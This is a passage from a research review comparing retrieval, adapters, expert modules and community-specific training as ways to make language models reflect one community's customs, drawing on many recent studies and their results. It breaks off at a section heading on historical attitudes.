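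w = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

The system would advise about 52% of Indonesian hosts to open the present at once, compared with a true rate of 20%. With the norm stated in the prompt, the figure was 26%. The three 80% rates are invented, and a failure can also produce a wrong custom instead of the default. But the example shows how a system can perform fairly well at every stage and still give mostly American advice.

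### Customs that nobody wrote down

Online communities might seem an easy case, since many of them publish rules. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, compiled about 25 norms for giving support in five Reddit communities where people discuss recovery from opioid use. Only six of these norms appeared in the communities' written rules, among them respecting anonymity and not prescribing doses. The researchers found others by comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring comments under 50 posts, and they took some from a review of 61 articles on online health communities. These included offering hope and not overwhelming a distressed person with information. (The norms that came only from the articles may not hold in all five communities.)

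Vote scores are some of the best evidence of what a community approves of. Comments that members voted down stay in the archive, and if an engineer indexes comments without their scores, a retriever that compares only text can't distinguish them from comments members liked. Newspaper archives don't have scores, so this evidence isn't available for them.

Lee, Song and Kang (2026) caution in *CORAL*, a study of retrieval from Wikipedia, that encyclopedias may underrepresent informal norms and practical know-how. Scholarship is one alternative. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (2026) introduces a corpus of journal articles on various cultural groups within Indonesia. A scholar writing for strangers is probably more likely than a columnist to state a custom outright. But the scholar may be an outsider, so a curator would have to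 decide whether such articles belong in a community-only index.

A community can also ask its members what their norms are. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re³Culture. Participants picked a topic, such as obligations to parents, and completed sentences about what people in their culture encourage or avoid. This produced over 20,000 written principles, in the explicit form that models follow best. Participants answered once for what they believed their community expects and once for what they personally thought right. The two sets of answers were similar but not the same, so an archive of such statements should record which kind each one is.

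### Finding the right passage

A curated collection can miss a custom even when many people have written about it. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge base from four existing cultural datasets and compared it with Google search. The knowledge base covered many countries rather than one community, but it had the same limits as any curated collection. The researchers tested three small models, of which only Gemini 1.5 Flash could use the search, on NormAd's stories about acceptable behavior and BLEnD's questions about everyday life. The tests covered ten countries, including Indonesia.

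Gemini got its best results with the search on both tests. One BLEnD question asks for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, and the right option is "coffee", meaning the Ethiopian Coffee club. Without retrieval, Gemini chose Real Madrid. On questions about Ethiopia, it scored 60% alone, 63% with the best version of the knowledge base and 74% with the search. Results for the other two models were mixed. The knowledge base helped GPT-4o mini on BLEnD, but on the NormAd stories it helped only when the prompt didn't also give a value.

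For those stories, the knowledge base often returned passages about the right country but a different situation, or the right situation but a different country. A community-only index would remove the passages about other countries, but it could still return an Indonesian column on wedding gifts when the host asks about a birthday.

Loosely related passages can be worse than none. *NORMCRAFT* trains one model to write out the norms that apply to a situation and has a second model use them in its answer. For comparison, the researchers also tried retrieval. They searched 2,016 norm statements drawn from the system's own training data, which covers 124 countries and regions, and gave the three closest matches to Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows how often its answers mentioned the expected norm on two sets of questions that call for cultural awareness, SafeWorld and CultureBank:

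| What Qwen3.5-4B received | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 52% | 81% |
| Three norms that matched by words | 51% | 45% |
| Three norms that matched by meaning | 49% | 50% |
| Norms written by the specially trained model | 77% | 82% |

The researchers don't explain why retrieval did so badly on CultureBank. A store covering 124 countries probably returned many norms for the wrong place, which a partition would prevent. However, a small archive creates a similar risk, because a retriever that must return three passages will do so even if none is relevant. The operator could set a minimum similarity so that the search can return nothing. When an untrained 9B model first turned the retrieved norms into guidance for the particular situation, retrieval raised the CultureBank figure from 68% to about 70% but still lowered the SafeWorld one.

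These were also short, explicit statements written with help from other models rather than a community's own texts, so the experiment does not show how well a model would cope with columns and forum posts.

Searching the whole web can make a model more likely to stereotype. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked models to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype, such as being "a fighter", and counted only "unsure" as correct. Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search than on its own. The knowledge base did much less harm. This favors a curated archive over the open web, provided the curators notice stereotypes in their own community's writing about its neighbors.

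### Inferring a custom from examples

Even if the retriever finds the column in which the presents stayed in a pile by the door, the model still has to work out whether leaving them there was the custom or just what happened at one party.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference with invented norms, which no model could have learned in training. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two models discussing difficult multiple-choice questions. The two followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed it too. Otherwise they replied "No response." By learning the rule, the newcomer could get reasoning that made its answers more accurate.

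Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the rule, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. Ordinary RAG similarly puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model to infer the rule from them. Newcomers did much better when a separate step edited their messages to match the group's. In some versions, this step first wrote down what the rule seemed to be. Success still varied widely with the kind of rule and the model that did the editing.

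The researchers then gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one group, the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's summary also required a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", all of which were personal habits. Models that followed the real rule more closely tended to copy more of these habits. Comparing accepted messages with rejected ones reduced the copying but did not stop it.

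The models didn't become more selective even when copying carried a penalty. The researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up much of that limit, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models, was then less than half as accurate and less than half as successful at following the rule. Children also copy pointless actions, but experiments have found that they do so less when copying has a downside.

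An archive written by a few prolific columnists poses the same difficulty, because their personal habits will recur in it as regularly as the community's customs. Real customs should be easier for a model than invented ones if it has seen them in training, but that is less likely for a small community. A community's archive is also unlikely to record disapproval as consistently as the experiment did, so a model may learn more from complaints, apologies and advice columns, which show what people objected to, than from cheerful accounts of parties.

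The language of a question can also change what a model infers from the same text. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, studied questions about disputed territories. In one case, a search returned the same neutral English passage on the Spratly Islands for questions in several languages. GPT-4o concluded that the islands belong to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, and to China when asked in simplified Chinese. It cited the evidence to explain both answers.

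Values are even harder to infer, because people reach the same decision for different reasons. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore stressed accuracy, while the one from China stressed public safety and social order. A model could not tell which value was behind a column that stated only their shared conclusion, and the difference would matter when a question required choosing between accuracy and order.

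### Knowing the custom and not using it

A model may have learned a relevant custom but leave it out of its answer. Two results in *NORMCRAFT* suggest that this is common on SafeWorld, where the norm is often a side issue in an ordinary request. The researchers' example is a request for sunscreen advice in a place with expectations about clothing. Qwen3.5-4B's direct answers mentioned the expected norm 52% of the time. The figure was 75% when the model first listed the norms that applied and then answered with that list in its prompt. It had received no documents or extra training, so it must have had much of the knowledge already.

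Asking the model to reason in general terms before answering raised the figure only to 58%, so the benefit seems to come from asking about norms specifically. The operator of a community-only index could likewise have the model first state what the retrieved columns imply about local custom. Listing norms first does not help with every kind of question, though. On CultureBank, it lowered the figure from 81% to 70%, partly because the researchers scored a failed list as zero on that test.

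Giving a model more knowledge about a culture also doesn't guarantee that members of that culture will notice a difference in its writing. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had Gemini write stories set in ten countries, for example about people of different ages sharing a meal in Mexico. It wrote some with the knowledge base, some with the web search and some with neither. Nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three methods (p = 0.827), although the study was large enough to detect a reasonable effect.

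This is partly because Gemini sometimes summarized information instead of telling a story when it used the search, and the raters marked it down. The Mexican story did mention more specific dishes and games with either kind of retrieval. The researchers distinguish between knowing facts about a culture and writing like someone who has lived in it, and retrieval helped mainly with the facts. The host in Jakarta mostly needs the facts, but tone would matter if the host also wanted help writing to a guest who felt slighted.

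A model should not apply every norm it infers correctly. Members of the opioid recovery communities value comments that share personal experience. Mittal and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, answer 17,341 requests for support from these communities, without giving it any of the members' comments. In about 30% of its replies, GPT-4 described a supposed personal experience, and in one it claimed to have gone through quitting the medication. It also used the word "addicts", which members may use jokingly about themselves but which can be stigmatizing when a model uses it. An index full of first-person comments might well make both problems more common, so an operator would need to mark which norms apply only to members.

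### General profiles and particular situations

Researchers can avoid the problem of unstated norms by starting from survey answers instead of a community's texts. *ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) used the World Values Survey. A language model summarized each of about 97,000 respondents in two paragraphs, one on values and one on demographic details such as country, age, religion and education. To predict how a new person would answer a question, the system found the respondents with the most similar demographic details and put three of their profiles in the prompt.

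Seo and colleagues tested the system on six regional surveys, reducing every answer to one of two sides, such as agree or disagree. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini:

| Survey | Question alone | With the person's demographic details | With details and retrieved profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 56% | 57% | 60% |
| United States | 60% | 76% | 78% |
| China | 40% | 48% | 54% |
| India | 61% | 62% | 70% |
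| Latin America | 42% | 47% | 50% |
| Africa | 39% | 56% | 60% |
| Average | 50% | 58% | 62% |

The difference between the last two columns shows what the retrieved profiles added to the model's own assumptions about such a person. The gain averaged about 4 percentage points and was largest for India and China. The pattern was similar for Gemini 1.5 Flash, except that the profiles didn't improve accuracy for Latin America. Accuracy was slightly lower with ten profiles than with three.

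So retrieval can make a model more accurate about people it would otherwise misrepresent. But the profiles come from one worldwide pool, and they are a language model's summaries of answers to social scientists' questions, not text that community members wrote for one another. And the system predicts survey answers, which is a different task from advising someone at a birthday party.

In Re³Culture, participants completed a standard questionnaire about their values and later ranked the values that mattered in particular situations. Yao and colleagues tested whether the questionnaire could predict which of two values a person would rank higher in a situation. It was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. On average, participants put conformity ahead of self-direction in questions of law and social justice, but put self-direction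 well ahead in decisions about their own lives. An accurate profile of a community's values may therefore be very little help in predicting what its members would do with a present.

A similar gap appears in online communities. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 in 2020. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro simulate the comment each community would make. The prompt contained the article alone, the article and the community's name, or the article, name and official community description with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 then labeled the tone and attitude of the real and simulated comments.

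Across all 207 communities, naming the community helped the models match how negative each one tended to be and how much its attitudes varied. They improved much less at predicting reactions to a particular article. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of comments with the right attitude was 63% without the name, 62% with it, and 60% with the description and reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 59% to 63% with the name, which only matched the older model's result without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got better at ranking articles from worst to best received, but the correlation with the real ranking was still only 0.34.

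A model can match a community's general profile and still get individual predictions wrong, as its use of sarcasm shows. About 22% of real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote without knowing the community. With the description and reasoning, Gemini's share fell to 22%, but its comments matched the tone of a real reaction less often (31%, down from 36%). It had learned how much sarcasm to use, but not which news provoked it. Similarly, a model could advise exactly 20% of Indonesian hosts to open their presents at once, but give that advice to the wrong hosts.

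The benefits also varied across communities. When given the most context instead of the article alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched tone better in 71 communities and worse in 103. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in 88 and worse in 88. An average improvement across communities would therefore not show whether the system had improved for the people in any particular one.

Wen and colleagues gave models the names and descriptions of communities but not their posts. Their experiment therefore measures what models can do with the information they already have about a community, and models might do better with retrieved posts. However, posts do not guarantee the right tone. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave models the comment histories of real Reddit users, and the models still understated joy and overstated anger. In the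 COVID-19 study, models also wrote negative comments about news that members had not reacted to negatively.

### Does excluding other communities' texts help?

A brief literature search found no experiment on norms that compares a community-only index with a mixed one on the same model. Such a comparison would isolate the effect of restricting the index to one community. Two experiments with Wikipedia come close, one on cultural knowledge and the other on territorial disputes.

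Lee and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, and varied which of 13 language editions of Wikipedia it could search. They tested it on BLEnD, whose questions were all in English, and on Korean-language questions about Korean culture. They divided the BLEnD questions by how much digital text and technology exists for each community's language:

| Where the model searched | BLEnD, least-resourced languages | BLEnD, middle group | BLEnD, best-resourced languages | Korean questions |
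|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55.7% | 63.1% | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| The community's language only | 51.9% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 53.5% |
| English only | 56.8% | 65.5% | 71.3% | 56.1% |
| The community's language and English | 56.1% | 65.9% | 71.2% | 54.2% |
| All 13 languages | 56.6% | 65.9% | 69.8% | 50.8% |

On the Korean questions, searching only Korean Wikipedia worked better than searching everything, as supporters of partitioning would hope. But on BLEnD, searching only in the community's language was worse than not searching at all, even for well-resourced languages. English Wikipedia alone beat the community's own edition in every comparison, including the Korean one, for which a much larger model had first translated the questions.

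Lee and colleagues blame sparse coverage and misleading passages. Language probably also played a part, since a small model may struggle to use a Sundanese article to answer a question in English. The comparison also favors English because English Wikipedia has more articles, and a fact about Ethiopian football is equally true in any language. A test of norms might not favor English, since an English article on gifts could bring in the custom that the partition is supposed to keep out.

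The best results came from the system that Lee and colleagues propose, in which a larger model chooses which Wikipedia editions to search for each question, discards weak passages and rewrites the search if necessary. This raised accuracy to between 60% and 62% for the least-resourced languages and to about 59% on the Korean questions, though some of that gain may come from the larger model's own knowledge. For questions about Sundanese speakers in West Java, the system often searched Indonesian Wikipedia as well as the Sundanese edition. A small community might likewise do better to borrow selectively from a neighbor than to rely on its own thin archive, though it would risk absorbing the neighbor's customs.

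Li and colleagues asked models who owns each of 251 disputed territories, using the languages of the countries that claim it, and measured how often the answers agreed across languages. For GPT-4o mini, agreement fell from 79% without retrieval to 72% when the model received passages only in the language of the question. For GPT-4o, it fell from 80% to 77%. But for Command-R, a model trained specifically for retrieval, agreement rose from 64% to 74%, and to 79% when the passages came from a mixture of relevant languages. Limiting passages to the language of the question therefore kept Command-R's answers further apart than mixed-language retrieval did, but less than no retrieval did.

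Li and colleagues wanted consistent answers, so they count the mixed index as the better one. For a partition meant to preserve real differences, the same result is a reason to keep the sources apart. Wikipedia's neutrality policy probably limited the effect, since every edition is supposed to describe a dispute fairly. The models usually favored the country whose language the question was in, but this reversed when the researchers gave them passages in a rival claimant's language. Even fairly neutral texts can evidently shift an answer toward one side, and a community's newspaper columns would rarely be so neutral.

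## Do community-trained models and adapters do better than retrieval?

Nobody has shown that community-trained models and adapters follow local norms better than retrieval does. Training can teach a model a lot about a community, but in the systems researchers have built so far, a shared model still supplies part of every answer. One of the best-known systems also did worse on health questions than a model given a simple instruction in its prompt.

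Training is still worth trying because a retriever gives the model only a few passages at a time, and models struggle to infer a custom from a few examples. Training on the whole archive includes every column about birthday parties, so the model might learn that the presents stay by the door even if no columnist says so.

### Small models that advise a large one

*Modular Pluralism* trains six community models on political news and social media, mostly American. These models write comments for a large model, which can be commercial. The large model can use the comments in three ways, one of which is to select the comment that best fits a requested perspective.

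It can also summarize all six comments in one response, which suits a user who wants to see the range of reasonable views. The third method predicts how a whole population would answer. The large model reads each comment separately and gives a probability for every possible answer. The system then averages the six sets of probabilities, weighting each by that community's share of the population.

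In 2024 all three methods looked promising. In one test of selection, ChatGPT had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either. It was right 60% of the time alone, 66% with an instruction to reflect diverse values, and 73% with the community models. Averaging brought the large models' answers about 15% closer to survey responses from around the world. The improvement was largest for the United States (26%) and smallest for Nigeria (9%), as one might expect from the training texts.

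The researchers then found that adding a model trained on descriptions of Asian culture brought answers closer to surveys in Japan and India, and adding one for African culture brought them closer to surveys in Nigeria and Kenya, by 5% to 7%. But when they replaced all six political models with models of the continents, answers matched the world surveys slightly less well. Using both sets together worked best. This is slight evidence against a strict partition, although the combined set also had the advantage of more models.

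*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with several voices, treats such systems as evidence that pluralistic outputs are technically achievable. They are evidence that a system can produce varied views, but it is harder to determine whether each view is faithful to the community it represents.

### The test on health questions

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *Vital*, tested the same community models with eight large models, using about 13,100 situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions related to health. One situation is refusing a vaccination, where the relevant values include personal autonomy and the duty to protect others. For the summarizing method, the researchers measured how many of the relevant values appeared in each response:

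| What the large model received | Average share of values covered |
|---|---|
| The situation alone | 26.1% |
| An instruction to reflect diverse views | 30.5% |
| A comment from one chosen community model | 22.8% |
| Comments from all six community models | 20.1% |

These averages are for post-trained models. The instruction beat the six community models in all eight cases. The selection method also did much worse than the simpler approaches. Averaging did relatively well and was sometimes best.

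The measure is somewhat unfair to the community models because it checks a response one sentence at a time. ChatGPT wrote about 5 sentences when it summarized the models' comments and 12 when it followed the instruction, so some summary sentences may have combined several arguments and therefore matched none of the values. Human judges rated the summaries more favorably than GPT-4 did, but both preferred the responses ChatGPT wrote when following the instruction.

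The six comments alone covered 47.8% of the values, so a large model lost more than half of that coverage when it rewrote them. Shetty and colleagues attribute this partly to the large model's tendency to favor comments in certain positions in the list.

The community training itself also seems to have added little. The researchers replaced the six trained models with ordinary copies of Mistral-7B, each playing a role suited to the situation. Six roles covered 44.2% of the values and ten covered 49.4%. But the trained models had learned from political news, which is unlikely to teach a model much about medicine.

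Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, dropped the community texts altogether. For each situation, one model invents six characters, such as a "public health steward" who values collective wellbeing. A second model writes a comment as each character, and a large model combines the comments in the same three ways. With all seven large models they tried, this method covered more values than the trained community models did. On questions from *Modular Pluralism*'s own tests, Llama 2 13B covered 30% of the values with the characters and 22% with the community models.

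The result is less impressive than it looks because the main comparison omits what had been the strongest method, an instruction to reflect diverse views. Judging by the figures in *Vital*, the characters beat that instruction with only three of the seven models. Zhong and colleagues report two very different scores for one of those three, 42.7% and 25.5%.

Invented characters are also a poor substitute for a community. They come from a model's parametric knowledge, so they can bring out views already in it but can't supply a custom the model never learned. The host in Jakarta also doesn't need a response that covers many values. The health studies provide good evidence against passing a community's views through another model's summary, but much less evidence about whether training on a community's texts can capture its norms.

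### How the default returns

*Modular Pluralism* used an automated check to measure what the large model does with the comments. The check found that 51% of the comments were reflected in at least one sentence of the final response, and that 34% of the sentences did not follow from any comment, so the large model had added them. Stronger large models used more of the comments but also added more of their own. The researchers consider these additions useful when the comments have missed a point of view. For the host in Jakarta, however, the large model might add the American advice to open the present and admire it.

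A community model's comment reaches the large model as text in the prompt, just as a retrieved column does, so it can conflict with the large model's memory in the same way. One possible advantage is that the comment can state a custom that the columns only imply. But the small model may have got the custom wrong, and the host has no source to check it against.

Selecting a comment is also risky, because the large model picks the one it rates as sounding most Indonesian. If the model has learned a stereotype of Indonesia, it may pick the comment closest to that stereotype.

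Averaging doesn't cancel the default, because the same large model produces every set of probabilities. Suppose the American and Indonesian communities in the toy example each make up half of a population, so that 55% of all hosts open presents at once. If the comments have a weight of 0.5, the large model's answer rates are 85% after the American comment and 50% after the Indonesian one. The average is 67.5%, halfway between the true rate and the model's default of 80%. Adding more communities would not fix this, because their rates would also be shifted toward the default.

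An operator could avoid the rewriting by showing users the community model's own answer. Users would then get the abilities of a small model, and its weights would still contain the default of Mistral, the model it started from. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also objects that running several models for each question adds complexity and delay, and proposes training one small model to present a range of views instead.

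### One adapter for each culture

An adapter needs no second model to rewrite its answer, because it acts while the shared model is writing. In each layer where an engineer installs it, the adapter adds a correction to what the shared weights produce:

layer output = (shared weights × input) + adapter's correction

The shared weights contribute to every word, so an adapter's correction has to be large enough to outweigh them where customs differ. Adapters are also small. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a typical rank-16 adapter has less than 1% as many weights as the part of the layer it corrects.

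CultureManager, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, trains one adapter per culture. GPT-4o writes web searches about a culture and a task, summarizes the results, and turns the summaries into about 1,000 training examples per culture. Given a text, the shared model classifies it by culture and then switches on that culture's adapter. If no culture on the list fits, it uses no adapter.

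The researchers tested the system on moderation tasks in five languages, such as detecting Arabic hate speech and Chinese spam. They also trained models on World Values Survey answers, either from one culture or from all five together, and repeated this with an enlarged version of the survey data. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of offending texts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

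| Language | Survey data, separate | Survey data, joint | Enlarged data, separate | Enlarged data, joint | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.0 | 37.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 23.0 | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 45.4 | 53.4 | 50.6 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 52.6 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 61.7 |

CultureManager has the highest score in every row, but its training examples resembled the test tasks and the survey answers did not. Comparing separate and joint training on the same data is a fairer test of partitioning. Separate training scored higher for four of the five languages with the original survey data, but joint training scored higher for three of the five with the enlarged data. When the same comparisons on a quiz about five countries are included, separate training scored higher in 11 of 20, about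 what chance would produce.

Training one model on all of CultureManager's own examples together lowered its scores more than training on the survey data did. The paper attributes this to the variety of task formats. Separate adapters may therefore have helped mainly by keeping spam detection apart from other tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether Turkish and Spanish customs interfere with each other in a model's weights.

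The shared model chose the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. But in the moderation tasks, each culture had its own language, which makes the culture easy to identify. A host who asks in English without mentioning Indonesia might get no adapter, and so the shared model's default. An operator who serves only one community can avoid this by leaving that community's adapter on. *CuMA* (2026) instead blends adapters based on a user's demographic details, so that conflicting values pass through different weights.

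### Changing all of a model's weights

In *NileChat*, El Mekki, Atou and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a whole model, Qwen-2.5-3B, for speakers of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The internet contains little text in these dialects, so they generated much of the training text with Command R+, a model about 35 times larger. Command R+ translated 5.5 million educational texts from English and wrote stories, essays, reviews and conversations in the dialects. The prompts for the stories and other new texts combined local news or Wikipedia articles, proverbs and television dialogue with a description of a person based on a World Values Survey respondent.

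The researchers added web pages about local food, festivals and crafts. They also included English, French, standard Arabic, mathematics and code to preserve what the model had already learned. The total came to 98.6 billion words.

NileChat learned a lot about local culture. When another model graded answers to questions about Egypt and Morocco from 0 to 10, NileChat scored 5.7 for Egypt and 5.9 for Morocco, compared with 2.9 and 2.3 for the standard chat version of Qwen-2.5-3B. However, Google's Gemma-3-4B, a general model that is only slightly larger, scored 7.6 for Egypt and 5.4 for Morocco without any of this training. The grader was also a Gemma model, which may have inflated that model's scores. A community might therefore gain as much from choosing a better base model as from retraining a weak one.

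NileChat also matched people's survey answers more closely than that chat version did on 11 of 13 topics in each country. In Morocco, religious values were one of the two exceptions. The training data included descriptions of people drawn from the same survey, which probably helped NileChat on this test.

The scoring also rewards one-sided answers, because a model's score on each question is the share of people who chose the same option. Suppose 80% of Indonesian hosts set a present aside. A model that always advises this scores 0.80. A model that advises it 80% of the time, as a faithful model would, scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average.

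El Mekki and colleagues trained separate Egyptian and Moroccan versions of NileChat in the last stage, then merged them by averaging their weights, so the finished model had no partition between the two countries. NileChat shows that one small model can learn about two communities at once, but not whether keeping the versions separate would have made each one more faithful to its community.

The texts that Command R+ wrote may also have passed some of its default on to the new model, as happened when Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's outputs. El Mekki and colleagues acknowledge that the generated texts lack humor, sarcasm and knowledge that people leave implicit, all of which a newspaper columnist would have supplied. Their method also requires a large model that can already write in the community's language. Training from scratch would avoid inheriting a base model's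 default, but it needs far more text.

### Experts that an owner can withdraw

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues built from separately trained experts, gives data owners the most control. It combined a public expert with seven others, each trained on about 50 billion tokens of one kind of text. The average score on 31 benchmarks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4, a gain of about 24%, although the researchers' headline figure is 41%. Much of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8 to 49. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model expresses a community's values or gives advice that its members would accept.

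Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. Removing a community's expert might similarly remove that community's customs from the model and leave everything else intact, but nobody has tried this.

The router could handle norms poorly. It compares each token with a numerical profile of each owner's texts. Shi and colleagues subtract a little from every private expert's score, so the router chooses a private expert only if it matches clearly better than the public one. This penalty is sensible when the experts have never trained together, but it makes the public model the fallback, and the router did use the public expert often. A question about a birthday present looks much like ordinary web text, so it might barely activate an Indonesian expert.

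*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the layers the experts share works for pretraining but not for post-training. Its method instead lets each owner's training change the shared layers, then averages the results. Each owner's data therefore affects weights that everybody uses, so removing an owner's expert would not remove all of the data's influence unless the operator merged the model again without that expert.

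Training an expert only on specialized examples also severely damaged its general abilities. Mixing in general examples prevented most of the damage, but a community that did this would bring back some of the outside preferences it wanted to exclude.

### Weights or an index?

None of these projects built both a retrieval index and a trained module from the same community archive, so there is no direct evidence about which would be more faithful. In the closest comparison on norms, Arif and colleagues improved Llama's advice much more by stating the norm in the prompt than by training an adapter.

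An index should therefore work better for customs that somebody has written down plainly. Training is more promising for those that people leave unstated, and for dialects that the shared model handles badly. The practical differences are clearer:

| Method | Community data in the main study | To correct one custom | To withdraw one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community-only index | Can start with a few passages | Edit or add a passage | Delete its passages |
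| Community model advising a large one | A corpus of news or social media | Retrain the small model | Retrain the small model |
| Adapter | About 1,000 examples per culture | Retrain the adapter | Retrain the adapter |
| FlexOlmo expert | About 50 billion tokens per expert | Retrain the expert | Retrain or remove the expert |
| Continued pretraining | Part of a 98.6-billion-word mixture | Train the model further | Retrain from the base model |

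Cost rises with the amount of data. El Mekki and colleagues used four A100 graphics processors for 1,096 hours to produce their data and another 750 hours to pretrain their model. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is about $15,000, excluding staff and later fine-tuning. The model's scores on reading and translation rose fastest over the first 10 billion tokens, so a shorter run might be enough to teach a dialect, but it is unknown whether it would be enough to teach customs.

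Some methods also need more computation per query. In one test, a version of FlexOlmo with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same base size. *FlexMoRE* replaces the full-size private experts with small adapters. *Modular Pluralism* runs six small models as well as the large one, but, like an index, it can work with a rented commercial model. The other methods require access to a model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

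Texts are easiest to withdraw from an index, since deleting a passage keeps it out of every later prompt. But an index also shows people the texts, while a trained module mostly hides them. Shi and colleagues tested how well training hides texts by giving models the first 32 tokens of mathematical documents and letting them continue. The mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.7% for the combined model and 0.1% for a public model not trained on them. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much a model can reveal about any one document.

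A community could use both methods, with an adapter for its dialect and unstated customs and an index for everything else. It would then have to keep the two consistent. If an elder corrects a passage in the index but nobody retrains the adapter, the old custom stays in the weights and contradicts the corrected passage, which is a context-memory conflict.

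## What changes when a model is trained only on one bounded corpus?

Training a model only on one bounded corpus is the strictest form of partition, because it removes the shared pretraining that adapters and expert modules keep. The model picks up the corpus's vocabulary, spelling and style more fully than a modern model does from a few sample passages. But it gives much weaker answers, and nobody has shown that it matches a society's moral attitudes better than a modern model that is told which society to imitate.

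The closest existing tests use historical text, treating a past society as a stand-in for a separate community. The comparison is imperfect because people in 1913 differed from us in knowledge as well as behavior. But historical text is useful for testing a partition, because any later fact in a model's answer shows that outside data has leaked in.

### Two models of the past

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation, so differences between the two should come from the training text.

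TypewriterLM, from June 2026, is smaller, and its training text ends earlier. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from books in Harvard Library's collections.

talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests overall, though about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap in knowledge. Poor scans probably explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. A community whose archive is on paper would have the same problem.

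The wording of a test matters too. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday scenes, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose. The model had to pick the most sensible continuation:

| Model | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 51% | 52% |
| TypewriterLM | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern, from 2019) | 48% | 41% |

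Qwen's lead over talkie fell from 15 points to 2. Standard tests may therefore underrate a model trained on one community's writing.

### What leaks through the boundary

Both teams measured the probability their models assigned to descriptions of historical events. That probability fell for events after their training cutoff, while the probability assigned by a modern Llama model stayed about level.

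Luo and colleagues also asked models directly about 1,744 events. talkie's chat version gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. For later events, neither model exceeded 0.1%, or 0.9% if the year could be wrong. These low figures are only partial evidence that no later text leaked into the training data, because a model that recalls little of its training data will also recall little of any leaked text.

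Some later text got into the training data. talkie contains a little information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced that answer to a serial that began before 1913, which the library had dated by its first year.

Enforcing a boundary is harder when texts are undated. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, set out to train a model on Chinese written before 1840 and at first dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because Liang is also the name of a dynasty. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century material but very little from the two centuries before 1840. Liu found some post-1840 texts even after thoroughly repairing the corpus. People rarely state their community in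 a forum post, so a community building its own corpus could easily make similar mistakes.

Luo and colleagues warn that later social values might also leak in, and that these are harder to detect than later events. They did not measure this leakage.

### Do the answers match the attitudes of the time?

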